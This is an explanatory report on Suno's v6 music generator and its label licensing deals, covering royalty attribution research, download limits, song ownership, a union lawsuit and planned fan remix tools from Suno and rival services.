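The global part is a clip's average influence on everything the model generates. The group part is its extra influence on a cluster of related songs, and the specific part is its remaining influence on one song. Depending on the model and method, the global part accounted for between 1% and 65% of the variation in scores, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. If a label used raw scores to pay a royalty on each song, part of the money would therefore keep going to the same recordings whatever people generated. *ARIA* (2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found a more extreme version of this problem, with some methods returning nearly the same tracks for every song.

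Removing the global part does not fully solve the problem, because the specific part depends on how the songs are grouped. When Han and colleagues grouped them by patterns in the scores instead of by genre, about half of the 50 top-ranked clips for a typical song changed under three of the methods. The choice of grouping could therefore change who gets paid.

Some of this matters less to Suno's partners than to a company paying royalties song by song. To divide a year's revenue share, a label needs each recording's average influence over the year, not its influence on each generated song. The global part measures something close to that average, and Han and colleagues compare it to a general payment for training. A label could also add up the scores across an artist's catalogue, which might cancel out some of the errors in individual tracks' scores.

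### Whether attribution is accurate enough to pay people

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested attribution at the level of whole catalogues. They further trained the model Stable Audio Open on music by 22 artists, then repeated this 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. This let them measure directly how much each catalogue contributed to 200 generated pieces and compare the results with estimates from two attribution methods.

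They call the accuracy of an estimate its informativeness:

informativeness = covariance(estimate, true contribution) ÷ variance(estimate)

With ordinary random error, this is 1 if the estimate is perfect and 0 if it is pure noise. They use it to recommend a royalty rate:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

The rate, which is between 0 and 1, applies to the revenue attributed to the artist. Risk aversion measures how much the artist prefers a steady income to an unpredictable one. The rest of the payment is a fixed fee, so an artist with a poor estimate should be paid mostly through the fee.

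For the typical catalogue, the variance from real differences in contribution was only about a twentieth of the variance from noise, an informativeness of about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, one of the values the researchers use, the royalty would be about 2.4% of the revenue credited to the artist. At most one of the 22 catalogues had estimates good enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, on 100 artists and a model that generates notes instead of audio, none did.

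The two audio methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A label dividing a fixed sum could correct for that difference if it affected everyone equally. Under one method, however, 6 of the 22 catalogues tended to get lower scores for the pieces to which they had contributed more, an error that would be harder to correct.

The case for the recommended royalty also depends on somebody wanting payments to track contributions. In the researchers' model, a company interested only in profit would always choose a fixed fee, because with a royalty it would have to compensate artists for the added risk. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason for labels not to rely on current attribution methods alone. It does not show how to set each artist's fee, which could be based on streams or track counts.

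A simpler approach is to look for training recordings that resemble the finished song. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a label could do it without Suno's help. But resemblance does not prove influence, and the search often misses the right recordings. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) further trained three music models on small, known sets of clips and generated songs from them. They then mixed those clips with 228,000 unrelated ones and searched for the clips most similar to each song.

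On average, the top ten results included 47% of the correct clips when the models had learned an instrument, 31% for a musician, 24% for a melody and 10% for a genre. These results are far better than chance. But the musician figure matters most for royalties, and the search missed more than two-thirds of those clips. Even with the search tuned for the task, the musician figure fell from 35% to 21% when Yu and Liu used training sets of six clips instead of three. The catalogues of Suno's partners are far larger, with many thousands of tracks.

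Keeping a record of the music a user supplies avoids much of the guesswork. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates instrumental parts only from identified audio and logs each source. One recording sets the sound and playing style, and another can set the harmony. When the researchers replaced the first recording, the sound changed but the harmony didn't, and replacing the second did the reverse. They propose using the first kind of input to credit the recording side and the second for the composition side.

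Most of these researchers work for Neutune, the Seoul company that makes the system, so they have an interest in finding it better than the alternatives. However, their view that influence estimates are not yet reliable enough for royalties agrees with the findings of Zhang and colleagues. The method is limited for v6 because someone who types "a slow country waltz about a lost dog" supplies no recording to log. It suits products where the user starts with a particular artist's song, as Suno plans for its remixes.

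None of these papers tested v6 or identified a Suno partner that uses attribution, and neither Brody nor Kyncl mentioned attribution when describing the payments. The gradient methods need access to the model, so Warner could not use them without Suno's cooperation. For now, the label seems more likely to divide the money by streams or by track, perhaps with adjustments it negotiates with its biggest artists.

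### Whether Warner's artists share in the subscription money

Kyncl promised in a note to staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would get a share of the money from Suno's current subscribers, but The Next Web reported that artists would have to wait for the later products.

Kyncl is better placed to know than The Next Web, because he runs the company that receives the money. The Next Web seems to be relying on Suno's launch announcement, which mentions paying artists only for the later opt-in products. Those products would bring a second kind of income, and the announcement does not rule out artists also receiving a share of the first. MusicRadar's report that Warner and BMG have both promised to compensate creators also supports Kyncl.

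However, Kyncl's note to staff praising the deal gave no percentage, date or method, so The Next Web's point that artists have no payment structure yet still fairly describes what the public knows. He also did not say whether artists would receive cash. The unrecouped singer in the example above shares in Suno's revenue because $16 comes off her balance, but she receives none of it as a performer.

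Warner's artists therefore probably have a claim on the subscription money, but many may see little or none of it. Their royalty statements will show what they receive. Labels often issue these only twice a year, so income from v6's first months might not appear until well into 2027.

### Demands for transparency, and the labels' replies

Musicians' organisations want to know what the labels have licensed and where the money goes. Ron Gubitz, executive director of the Music Artists Coalition, told Planet Money that his group is "not anti-AI". The coalition supports an open letter from musicians' advocates around the world that calls for informed consent from creators, a fair share of the value AI generates, and openness about how companies authorise, manage and make money from AI uses.

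Tiffany Red, a songwriter who founded the 100 Percenters, an advocacy group for music creators, asked about the settlements as well as future revenue. She wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal. If AI companies had used the song, she asked, "what percentage of that settlement comes to me?" Universal settled with Udio, but Warner's songwriters could ask the same about Suno. A payment for past copying is even harder to divide than subscription revenue, because it may cover songs the label never licensed for the new model.

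Session musicians play on recordings for a fee and often have no royalty contract through which Suno's money could reach them. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Warner over its deals with Suno and Udio, and Universal over its deal with Udio. The union accused both labels of failing to say which recordings they had licensed or to pay the musicians who played on them, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026).

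The union relies on a "new use" clause in its labour agreement with the labels. If a label uses a recording for a purpose the agreement does not cover, it must tell the union and pay the musicians. Versions of the clause date back to the 1940s, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026). The basic payment is what the musicians would have earned under the union's rates if they had made the recording for the new purpose. For some uses, such as video games, the agreement instead sets a percentage of the label's licensing income. The union has not specified how much it is owed for AI, leaving the amount to be decided at trial.

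The union makes many of its claims about the Suno agreement "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. It has not received the list of recordings it wants, so it can only allege that Warner licensed thousands of tracks covered by the labour agreement.

Warner and Universal have asked the court to dismiss the case, Planet Money reports. They argue that the existing agreement does not cover compensation for AI. The union also says the agreement does not cover AI training, but argues that the new-use clause therefore applies, because it is meant for purposes the agreement doesn't cover. Warner has publicly called its agreement with Suno "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone".

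If the union wins, Warner would have to name the recordings it licensed, the artists on them and the dates of the licences. That would answer much of what Rolling Stone asked Suno, at least for recordings that union members played on.

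## Downloads, distribution and claims on users' songs

While a song stays on Suno, rights holders earn only their share of what the user who made it pays for the service. If the user releases it on Spotify or Apple Music, the song can also earn streaming royalties. These go to the user by default, and no partner has announced that it gets a share. However, one sentence in Suno's terms could allow rights holders to collect some of that money.

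### The download limits

Paying subscribers could download as many songs as they liked until September 3, 2026, when Suno limited Pro subscribers to 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers to 60 (*An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, 2026). A song counts once, even if the user downloads it again in another format or as separate instrument and vocal tracks, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Unused downloads do not carry over to the next month.

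Subscribers who run out of downloads can buy more, but Suno had not published a price by mid-October, according to *Suno Download Limits*, a guide by Mubert, a competing music generator. Premier subscribers can also download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software.

Suno has since added a more expensive plan, Platinum. Terms.Law's legal guide, *Suno AI Music Rights*, gives these monthly prices and allowances as of November 29. The song counts assume five credits per song, as on Pro.

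| Plan | Price per month | Songs a user can generate | Downloads per month | Plan price per download |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free | $0 | About 10 a day | 0 | None |
| Pro | $10 | 500 | 20 | $0.50 |
| Premier | $30 | 2,000 | 60 | $0.50 |
| Platinum | $120 | 3,000 | 120 | $1.00 |

The terms of service seem not to have changed since September 3. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had found no newer version when it last checked, on October 21, and Terms.Law still treats the September text as current.

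Free users can play their songs and share links to them, but only for personal, non-commercial purposes and with credit to Suno. Suno and Warner had announced a ban on free downloads, which Suno later softened by allowing seven trial downloads over the life of an account. Mubert reports that this allowance applies only to accounts opened before September 3. Newer accounts get occasional trials.

It is less clear whether free users who upgrade gain commercial rights to songs they have already made. Suno says subscribers have commercial rights to any song they download while paying, which seems to include these songs, but Terms.Law advises against assuming so.

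Paying users get permission to sell a song when they download it. They cannot release or license it before then, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* explains. They keep this permission if they cancel their subscription. Recording a song as it plays does not give them permission, and Suno bans stream ripping, which Universal and Sony accuse the company of doing on YouTube.

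### Who owns an original generation

An original generation is a song that Suno makes from a prompt without basing it on an identified existing recording. When Music Business Worldwide asked whether Suno's partners had any claim on these songs, Brody said they were original creations and that "if you're a paying subscriber, you own the music". He said ownership would work differently for the planned remixes.

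Suno promises less in its contract than Brody did. It assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers whatever rights it owns in their songs, but it does not promise that any copyright exists. Suno also advertises commercial rights with its Platinum plan, but the assignment clause does not name that plan.

Suno may have no copyright to assign. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office does not count an ordinary text prompt as authorship. *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from the British composers' body PCAM, therefore calls the assignment "legally meaningless in practice". That goes a little too far, because the assignment at least makes it hard for Suno to claim the song later. Users keep the copyright in any lyrics or melody they wrote. British law can give copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever arranged for its creation, but Terms.Law notes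 that nobody has tested this rule on modern music generators.

A subscriber can earn royalties from a song without being able to stop other people from copying it. If someone uploads the same recording under another name, the subscriber can complain to the streaming service but may have no copyright to enforce in court.

Suno has changed how it describes ownership. In December 2025, shortly after the Warner settlement, it told paying users on its help pages that they "generally are not considered the owner", according to Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?*. By January 7, 2026, it was again telling subscribers there that they "own the songs", according to Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?*.

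Subscribers also bear much of the risk if a song copies someone else's. Suno does not guarantee that its songs are free of infringement. It limits its liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is larger, so the limit for someone paying $10 a month is $100. According to Neon Music, the terms in force in the spring also required users to cover Suno's legal costs if a song they generated led to a claim.

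### The clause on revenue from other platforms

Suno warns in its terms that "applicable rights holders may also have the right to collect revenue" from the distribution of users' songs on other platforms. Suno has not explained who these rights holders are or how they would collect.

The sentence may only describe rights that already exist, in which case users would owe nothing unless their songs copied someone else's work. If a user sets someone else's lyrics to music, or a generated melody copies an existing one, the owner could claim some or all of the royalties. YouTube already handles such claims through Content ID, which compares uploads with files that copyright owners have supplied.

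The clause could also prepare for a broader arrangement in which Suno's partners take a share of the royalties from every song made with models trained on their music. That would fit Warner's stated aim of being paid for music "on and off platform". But Spotify is not a party to Suno's contract with its users, so the contract alone could not make Spotify pay Warner. A streaming service or distributor would have to agree to divert the partners' share, or Suno would have to collect it from users.

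Suppose a song earns $100 in streaming royalties. On the narrow reading, the user keeps all of it except the distributor's charges. If the partners were entitled to a hypothetical 20%, the user would keep $80. If the song copied someone's melody, the user could lose most or all of the $100, whatever the clause means.

The narrow reading is more likely to describe what happens now. Under the clause, rights holders "may" have a right to collect, but that wording does not itself give them one, and no company has announced a system for collecting the money. Brody's answer supports this reading but does not prove it, because someone can own a song and still owe part of its income to another company. Permanent permission to sell a downloaded song also does not guarantee that the user will always keep all the proceeds.

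Before relying on streaming income, a user would need to know which companies could collect a share of it and at what rate, and whether a future agreement could apply to songs already on sale.

### One song's route through TuneCore

Suppose a Pro subscriber writes some lyrics about a lost dog, has v6 turn them into a slow waltz, and releases it through TuneCore.

| Stage | Payments | Checks |
|---|---|---|
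| Making the song | The subscriber pays Suno, which shares revenue with its partners | Suno removes artists' names from prompts and screens uploaded lyrics and audio |
| Downloading it | Nothing extra within the monthly limit | Suno counts the download and can mark the file |
| Sending it to TuneCore | Any fee TuneCore charges | TuneCore checks whether the song is eligible, including which AI model made it |
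| Streaming | The service pays recording royalties to TuneCore, which pays the subscriber | The service applies its own rules and looks for fake plays |
| Use of the composition | The service pays publishers or collecting societies | They need to know who wrote the music and words |

Shulman (2026) writes in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Audible Magic and Musixmatch do some of the screening at the first stage. If the subscriber had pasted in a famous song's lyrics, this check should have caught them.

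When a user downloads a song, Suno's terms let it record in the file which plan the user was on and whether the download was permitted. It can do this with metadata, a label stored alongside the audio that is usually easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove because it is hidden in the sound itself. Fingerprinting produces a compact description of the recording without changing the audio, and another company can compare that description with those in a database.

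Shulman said Suno's tools would resist tampering without affecting the sound, but he gave no test results. Suno had introduced watermarking and fingerprinting by September 8. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, Shulman (2026) said both would apply to music distributed through those companies. Users may edit their songs and convert the files, but they may not remove the marks to hide where a song came from. The European Union also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and services already operating in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

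TuneCore has to tell v6 songs from older ones because its parent company's agreement with Suno makes only songs from the new models eligible. In April, Believe and TuneCore said their detection technology was 99% reliable at identifying the model behind a track (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Believe, TuneCore, and Spotify crack down on unlicensed AI music in 2026*). If that means one error in every hundred songs, TuneCore would still wrongly reject some musicians' songs. Suno's marks could reduce those errors if TuneCore can read them.

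The waltz may be rejected even if it is eligible. In the spring, TuneCore required AI models to use fully licensed data and might also reject songs that seemed entirely machine-made (Whittaker, 2026, *TuneCore AI Music Policy 2026*). The Suno agreement addresses the licensing requirement. Believe (2026) announced that "all tracks created by artists" with the new model would become eligible. This suggests that it has also become less strict about songs that seem entirely machine-made, but it did not say so directly.

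Once the waltz is on a streaming service, TuneCore passes the recording royalties to the subscriber. She can also claim a share of the composition for the words she wrote, but v6 generated the melody, which may have no author under US law. Whether a collecting society would pay her for the melody depends on its rules for AI music.

Unless the third-party clause means more than it now seems to, Warner receives none of these royalties, only its part of the money from her subscription. With the hypothetical 20% revenue share, all the partners together would get $2 a month from a subscriber paying $10, or 10 cents for each of her 20 downloads. They would get no more than that even if the waltz became a hit and earned $50,000.

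The watermark could help the partners ask for more, because a streaming service could use it to count plays of Suno's songs. However, it could not show how to divide the money between Warner and BMG, because it identifies the service that made a song, not the recordings that influenced it.

### Why labels want limits

Streaming services divide much of their royalty money by plays, so an AI song that gets plays without bringing in new subscribers reduces what everyone else is paid. Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) points out that cheap home recording and distribution had already filled streaming services with music before generative AI. But AI makes it far cheaper to add more.

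Upload counts alone exaggerate how much money is at stake. AI tracks make up over half of Deezer's daily uploads but get only about 1% to 3% of the listening, according to figures quoted by VCG (2026) in *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service*. If a service had a $1 million royalty pool and AI songs got 2% of plays, they would earn $20,000.

Fraud could account for much of that. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it does not pay for the fake plays it detects. If the service in the example removed 85% of its AI plays, the rest would earn about $3,000. Fraudsters have a reason to upload many songs, because spreading fake plays across them makes each song look less suspicious. One artists' rights coalition called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory" before the limits, according to Music Business Worldwide.

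The limits make exporting songs in bulk much more expensive. Downloading 10,000 songs in a month used to require 20 Pro accounts, costing $200, and now requires 500, costing $5,000. In Suno Studio, however, five Premier accounts costing $150 could in theory still produce and download that many. Working in Studio may be slow enough to deter fraudsters, but Suno has not published evidence of this.

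The limits may also increase what the partners earn from Suno. A Pro subscriber who moves to Premier for more downloads pays $20 more a month. At a hypothetical 20% share, $4 of that would go to rights holders.

### Why users object

The limits also apply to songs people made when downloads were unlimited. In an example from Mubert, which has an interest in attracting Suno's customers, a Pro subscriber with 400 old songs would need 20 months to download them all. According to Suno's FAQ, someone who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads could cancel. The FAQ did not offer a refund, and under Suno's terms payments are non-refundable unless Suno decides otherwise.

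Some users also doubt Suno's explanation that it wants to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. VCG points out that Warner and Suno had announced monthly limits as part of their November 2025 agreement, and that Suno will sell extra downloads to users who reach the limits. Neither point disproves the concern about fraud, since Warner had its own reasons to want fewer AI songs on streaming services. But Suno did not mention in its August announcement that the limits came from its agreement with Warner.

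Shulman said the policy would not affect "the vast majority" of users, because most people make songs for themselves or their families. That is plausible, given how few songs anyone is likely to release, but he did not say how many songs subscribers had been downloading. The policy probably most affects people who use Suno for work, such as a video producer who needs 30 short pieces of music a month. On Pro, that producer now has to buy ten more downloads, at a price Suno had not published by mid-October, or pay three times as much for Premier.

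## The planned tools for remixing participating artists

Suno generates original songs from prompts. It also plans to let fans change existing songs by artists who agree to take part, and to pay those artists. By early December 2026, Suno did not appear to have released these tools, begun a public trial or named a participating artist.

### What Suno has announced

In his launch post for v6, Shulman wrote that Suno was developing "opt-in experiences built around individual artists". Artists who joined would be paid, and fans would get new ways to connect with them. A day earlier, he had promised musicians at Believe and TuneCore "new ways to collaborate with fans", but he did not mention remixing in either description.

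Brody told Engadget that the partnerships would allow people to "create music and remix music from participating artists". Remixing presumably means changing an existing song. Creating music could mean the same thing, or it could mean making a new song in a participating singer's voice or style, which would require different permissions. Brody did not say which he meant. According to Axios, he calls these products "phase two" of Suno's work with the music industry, with v6 as the first phase.

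Suno has not disclosed a launch date, a price, a formula for paying artists, or whether fans will be able to download their remixes. Some press coverage has guessed at these details. The phrase "paid fan remixes", for example, comes from The Rundown, which says only that fans could pay for remixes. Suno has promised to pay artists, but it has not said that it will charge fans for remixes. It might instead include the tools in its existing subscriptions and pay artists out of that income.

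Complete Music Update expects fans to share their remixes inside a "walled garden", a service whose users can play and share what they make but cannot download it or release it elsewhere. This is a reasonable guess, because record companies, and Universal in particular, seem to prefer this kind of AI product. But Suno has not confirmed it, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens", according to Music Business Worldwide. Even so, Suno could let subscribers download original generations while keeping reworked Warner songs on its own service.

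Warner chose the recordings it supplied for training v6, but a user who types a prompt cannot pick a Warner artist and open one of their songs. The Reuters report carried by KSL does not clearly separate the two phases. It describes v6 as a way to generate music "inspired by licensed music of participating artists", which makes it sound as though the artist products were already available.

### From the artist's consent to the finished remix

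A remix would probably involve five steps. Suno has announced some of them, and its partners' statements imply others.

| Step | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The artist agrees | Announced | Artists can choose whether to take part |
| The artist sets limits | Implied | Warner has promised its artists control over how AI products use their work and identity |
| A fan makes a version | Announced in outline | People will be able to remix participating artists' music |
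| Suno records a payment | Payment announced, method unknown | Artists will get paid, but Suno has not said what triggers a payment |
| The fan shares the version | Unknown | Suno has not said where fans can share it or whether they can download it |

Agreeing to remixes would be a separate decision from agreeing to training. It is unclear whether artists would opt in song by song or offer their whole catalogue. An artist might let fans remix an old hit but not a song about a dead parent.

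Artists might also be able to limit what fans do with a song. The Rundown points out that Warner's agreement promises artists and songwriters control over "whether and how" their voices, compositions and identities appear in AI products. The word "how" suggests that a singer could accept some changes and refuse others, perhaps allowing a new genre but not new lyrics. Suno has not described any settings for this.

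The editing features of v6 give some idea of what a fan might do. According to Shulman, users can edit a song in plain language and combine the vocals from one of their songs with the drums from another. If Suno offered the same features for participating artists' songs, a mashup of two artists' songs would need both artists to agree, and the limits they set might conflict.

Suno already has part of what it would need to record payments. In May 2025 it began letting users remix each other's songs as well as their own. Users could see every remix of a track, trace a remix back to its original, and control whether others could remix their songs (Suno, 2025). A similar record for artists' songs would show which song each fan had started from, so Suno would not have to estimate whose music had influenced the result.

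Suno would still have to decide what to count. Suppose 1,000 fans each make 10 versions of a song, and other users play those versions 100,000 times in total. Suno could pay for each of the 10,000 versions. It could instead pay for each play, and then most of the money might come from a few popular remixes. It could also pay the artist a fixed fee for joining, regardless of the number of versions or plays. Shulman's promise that artists will "get paid when they do" participate could describe any of these methods. Brody's reference to "additional revenue streams" suggests continuing income and not just a fee for joining, but it doesn't specify how Suno would calculate payments.

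### The permissions a remix needs

A fan remix could require up to five permissions, depending on how much of the original it keeps.

| What the remix uses | Who usually controls it | When Suno would need permission |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The label, or an independent artist | The remix keeps some of the original performance |
| Composition | The songwriters and their publishers | The remix keeps the melody or words |
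| Voice | The singer | Suno generates new singing that sounds like them |
| Name | The artist | Suno uses it to sell or label the remix |
| Likeness | The artist | Suno uses a photograph or other image of them |

For example, a fan might turn a pop song into a country waltz. If Suno generates a new performance with a different singer, the waltz uses the composition but none of the original recording. If the fan keeps the original vocals and changes only the instruments, the waltz uses both. If the fan also adds a new verse in the singer's voice, Suno needs permission to generate that voice. A new song in the same voice might need no licence for any existing recording or composition, but the singer would still have to agree.

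One company may not be able to grant all of this. Recording contracts often let a label use an artist's name and photograph to promote records, but older ones are unlikely to mention generating new vocals. If a song has a guest singer, a fan might want to change that person's voice too. Warner or BMG can license a song's two copyrights together only if it controls both.

### When a co-writer refuses

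Suppose a Warner singer wrote a hit with a friend, and each owns half of the composition. Warner controls the recording and the singer's half, and another publisher controls the friend's half. The singer agrees to fan remixes, but the friend does not want strangers rewriting the words.

Under US law, a co-owner of a jointly written song can normally license all of it non-exclusively without the other owner's consent, as long as they share the proceeds. In theory, the singer's side could license the song alone, but publishers usually license only their own shares, and the writers may have signed an agreement that prevents either from acting alone. British law requires every co-owner to consent. A service that operates in many countries would therefore have good reason to get the friend's permission or leave the song out.

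US law also has a compulsory licence for cover versions, which lets musicians record a published song for a set fee without asking its writers. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* quotes Eric Lane, a lawyer, wondering whether an AI song that closely resembles an existing one could count as a cover. If so, the friend's refusal might not matter for some remixes. But the licence does not allow changes to a song's basic melody or fundamental character, so a country version might qualify, but one with new lyrics probably would not. It also does not cover the original recording or the singer's voice.

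The friend might also be a Warner songwriter. Warner has promised both artists and songwriters a choice over whether new AI songs use their compositions. If the singer could agree for both of them, the friend would have no real choice, so the promise makes more sense if either writer can refuse. Warner has not explained what it would do when its own writers disagree.

This could leave odd gaps in what fans can remix. Even an enthusiastic artist might be able to offer only part of an album.

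### Who would own a remix

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that subscribers own the original songs they generate, but that ownership would differ for "derivative experiences with artists who opt in". He said this was because such a song is "no longer original music creation".

In copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation of a novel. Making one normally requires permission from the original's copyright owner. Someone who has permission can own the copyright in what they add, but not in the original.

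Suppose a fan rewrites the chorus of a participating artist's song and has Suno add a gospel choir. The songwriters or their publishers still own the melody and the remaining words, and the label owns any part of the original recording that the fan keeps. The fan may own the new words. The choir may have no owner, because Suno generated it. Suno tells subscribers that they own, in a loose sense, the original songs they generate, but it could not truthfully tell this fan even that about the remix.

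When someone remixes another user's song, Suno's existing terms make the two of them equal owners of any copyright in the new version, according to ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer* (2026). If Suno applied that rule to Warner's catalogue, a fan who changed one word could claim half of whatever copyright the new version had. Warner would be unlikely to agree to this, and might instead let fans play and share their remixes without owning them, or require them to assign any rights in their additions to the label. Suno has not said which approach it will take.

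Ownership would matter most if fans could release remixes on other streaming services. Suno's terms warn that rights holders may collect revenue from other platforms. This is puzzling for original generations but would make sense for remixes, because a songwriter whose melody earns money on Spotify would expect to be paid even if someone else changed the words.

### Why v6 blocks imitations of known artists

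Suno still stops v6 users from directly asking for a song in the likeness of a known artist or an existing song, Brody told Axios. Although Suno trained v6 partly on licensed recordings by known artists, a licence to train on a singer's recordings does not necessarily include permission to imitate the singer. Suno is already defending itself against musicians who say it exploited their names and voices. An imitation of a particular song could also infringe the composition, even if it contains none of the original recording.

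The block also protects the value of the planned tools. If anyone could type a famous singer's name and get a convincing imitation for free, that singer would have less reason to opt in, and fans would have less reason to pay for the authorised version. Suno would therefore have an incentive to keep the block even if no one were suing it, though Brody did not give this as a reason.

Imitation is hard to separate from influence. Copyright does not protect a general style, so anyone can make accordion-led folk-punk. Shulman says v6 "can understand the feeling behind a reference" and use it as a starting point for something original. The block seems meant to let users borrow a mood or a set of instruments without copying a recognisable person. The block may not always work. The musicians suing Suno say that a request for Willie Colón produced a song with his name in the lyrics.

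The planned tools would require Suno to make exceptions for participating artists while still blocking everyone else. Suno would also have to follow what each participating artist had agreed to. An artist might allow fans to change the backing music on one song, for example, but not to generate new songs in her voice.

### Ali Gatie's remixes

The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his original songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and production style. He told Axios that Suno had not impressed him when he first tried it several years earlier, but that he came back once it got better. He now gives it his rough ideas, gets demos back and finishes them with his producers.

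Gatie expects "this interactive listening experience" to be huge, and says it will benefit artists "if there is a way to monetize it". That condition suggests fans' remixes were not earning him money when he spoke to Axios in September. His experiment seems to use Suno's ordinary remix feature rather than an early version of the planned product. Axios presents it as an example of the concept and does not say that Suno included him in a trial.

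If the ordinary terms apply, Gatie and a fan would each own half of any copyright in the fan's remix. Gatie would also be responsible for making sure he had the right to upload the song. According to ConductAtlas' *AI Training License Over User Submissions*, an earlier version of the terms required people who uploaded music to confirm that Suno could train on it without payment or anyone else's permission. An artist who uploaded a song without asking a co-writer could therefore be liable if the co-writer objected.

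That arrangement may be tolerable for a musician who wants to experiment, but it would work poorly for a paid service with major artists. Their labels and publishers would want Suno to clear the rights before fans made remixes, and they would want to know in advance how much they would earn.

It is also hard to judge demand from Gatie's experience, because Axios does not report how many fans have made remixes, how many people listened to them, or whether any of those fans would have paid. According to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026), musicians at Believe and TuneCore can also opt in to Spotify's planned remix tool, so they may soon be able to compare Spotify's offer with Suno's.

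### The holiday songs

On December 2, 2026, Suno introduced a feature for remixing more than 40 holiday songs in several languages. Users open a song from a playlist and describe a new style, such as lo-fi, pop punk or gospel. They can also keep the melody and change the words, or combine the song with another. Suno's *Remix the holiday classics* (2026) says the feature is available on all plans, including the free one.

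This resembles the planned artist product in that the fan starts from a familiar song and changes part of it. The permissions are much simpler, at least for the three songs Suno named in its announcement. "Silent Night" dates from 1818 and "Jingle Bells" from 1857, so both compositions are in the public domain, and anyone can use them without permission or payment.

The words of "The Twelve Days of Christmas" are from the eighteenth century, but the familiar tune comes from an arrangement that the English composer Frederic Austin published in 1909. The arrangement's US copyright has expired, as it has for other works published before 1931. Austin died in 1952, so his copyright has also expired in countries where protection lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

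Suno did not say whether all the other songs are in the public domain. A holiday classic can still be under copyright, as "White Christmas", from 1942, is in the United States. A modern translation of an old carol can also have its own copyright. If the playlist includes songs like these, Suno would ordinarily need permission from their publishers.

The rights to a recording are separate from the rights to the song. Anyone can record "Silent Night", but a singer's 2020 recording of it still belongs to the singer or a label. Suno did not explain where the recordings came from. It seems most likely to avoid this problem by generating its own versions for fans to start from.

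Suno did not announce any payment for these remixes. If Suno made a new recording of a public-domain composition, it would not owe a songwriter or label anything for the song itself. Its partners would still receive their usual share of revenue from subscribers who use the feature.

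## Rival remix services and the case for major artists to join

Suno is one of several companies that want to let fans rework songs by well-known artists. Spotify, Suno's rival Udio, the start-up Klay and the voice-technology company ElevenLabs have all signed licences for similar services. Spotify has disclosed the most about how artists would earn money. It has also had trouble persuading enough artists to join, and Suno could face the same problem.

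### Spotify's paid add-on

On May 21, 2026, Spotify and Universal announced a tool for making AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. Spotify said it would sell the tool as an add-on to its Premium subscription, and that artists and songwriters would earn income "on top of what they already earn on Spotify". Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, signed a licence on August 4. The publisher Kobalt followed on August 13, then Believe and TuneCore on October 20.

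Sony and Warner were still negotiating with Spotify at the end of October, according to a Financial Times report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Kyncl's September note to staff, reported by Axios, counted Spotify among Warner's partners, which suggests he expected a deal. Spotify co-chief executive Gustav Söderström has said the company can launch even if some major labels haven't signed.

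The Financial Times' sources expect Spotify's remix add-on to launch in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps around the Grammy Awards on February 7, and to cost $4 to $5 a month. Neither the date nor the price is final. Fans could turn a folk song into a dance track, or make it sound as if a different artist were singing it. Only subscribers who buy the add-on could make remixes, but all Spotify users could play them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*.

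Each artist decides whether to take part, even if their label has signed a licence. Believe and TuneCore first ask artists whether they want to hear about AI programmes at all, and those who do then decide separately about Spotify's tool, according to Hypebot.

Artists would earn money from Spotify's tool in two ways. Christian Luiga, Spotify's chief financial officer, said in November that plays of remixes would earn money from the same pool as plays of any other song, according to Schwarzkopp's *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an* (2026). That money would go to the rights holders of the original. The add-on fee would bring in more income, which Spotify wants to share in a way that protects its own margin and the labels'.

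How the fee would be shared is unsettled. 송 (2026), in *스포티파이 AI 리믹스, 유니버설 계약은 끝났지만 주요 스타 설득이 원로보다 어렵다*, a Korean article that draws on Complete Music Update's reporting, says Spotify usually keeps 30% to 35% of revenue and may want more to cover the cost of running the AI. In discussions of Universal's AI deals, some people have proposed paying artists their ordinary streaming royalty, usually a minority share, and others an equal split. It is also unclear how much would go to the artist whose song a fan remixes and how much to an artist whose voice the fan borrows.

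Only the add-on fee would bring new money into the system. Suppose a streaming pool contains $100 and listeners play 1,000 songs, 10 of them by one artist. She earns $1. If listeners also play two remixes of her songs, she has 12 of 1,002 plays and earns about $1.20, while the other artists together lose about 20 cents. If they play the two remixes instead of two of her originals, she still earns $1. Söderström is therefore right that fan remixes can increase an artist's share of the pool, but the increase comes out of other artists' shares.

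### Udio, Klay and ElevenLabs

Like Suno, Udio started as a service that generated songs from prompts. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner that November, and later signed licences with Merlin and Kobalt. Its planned app is called Starstruck, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Subscribers would be able to make remixes and covers, as well as new songs in the voices of artists who agree.

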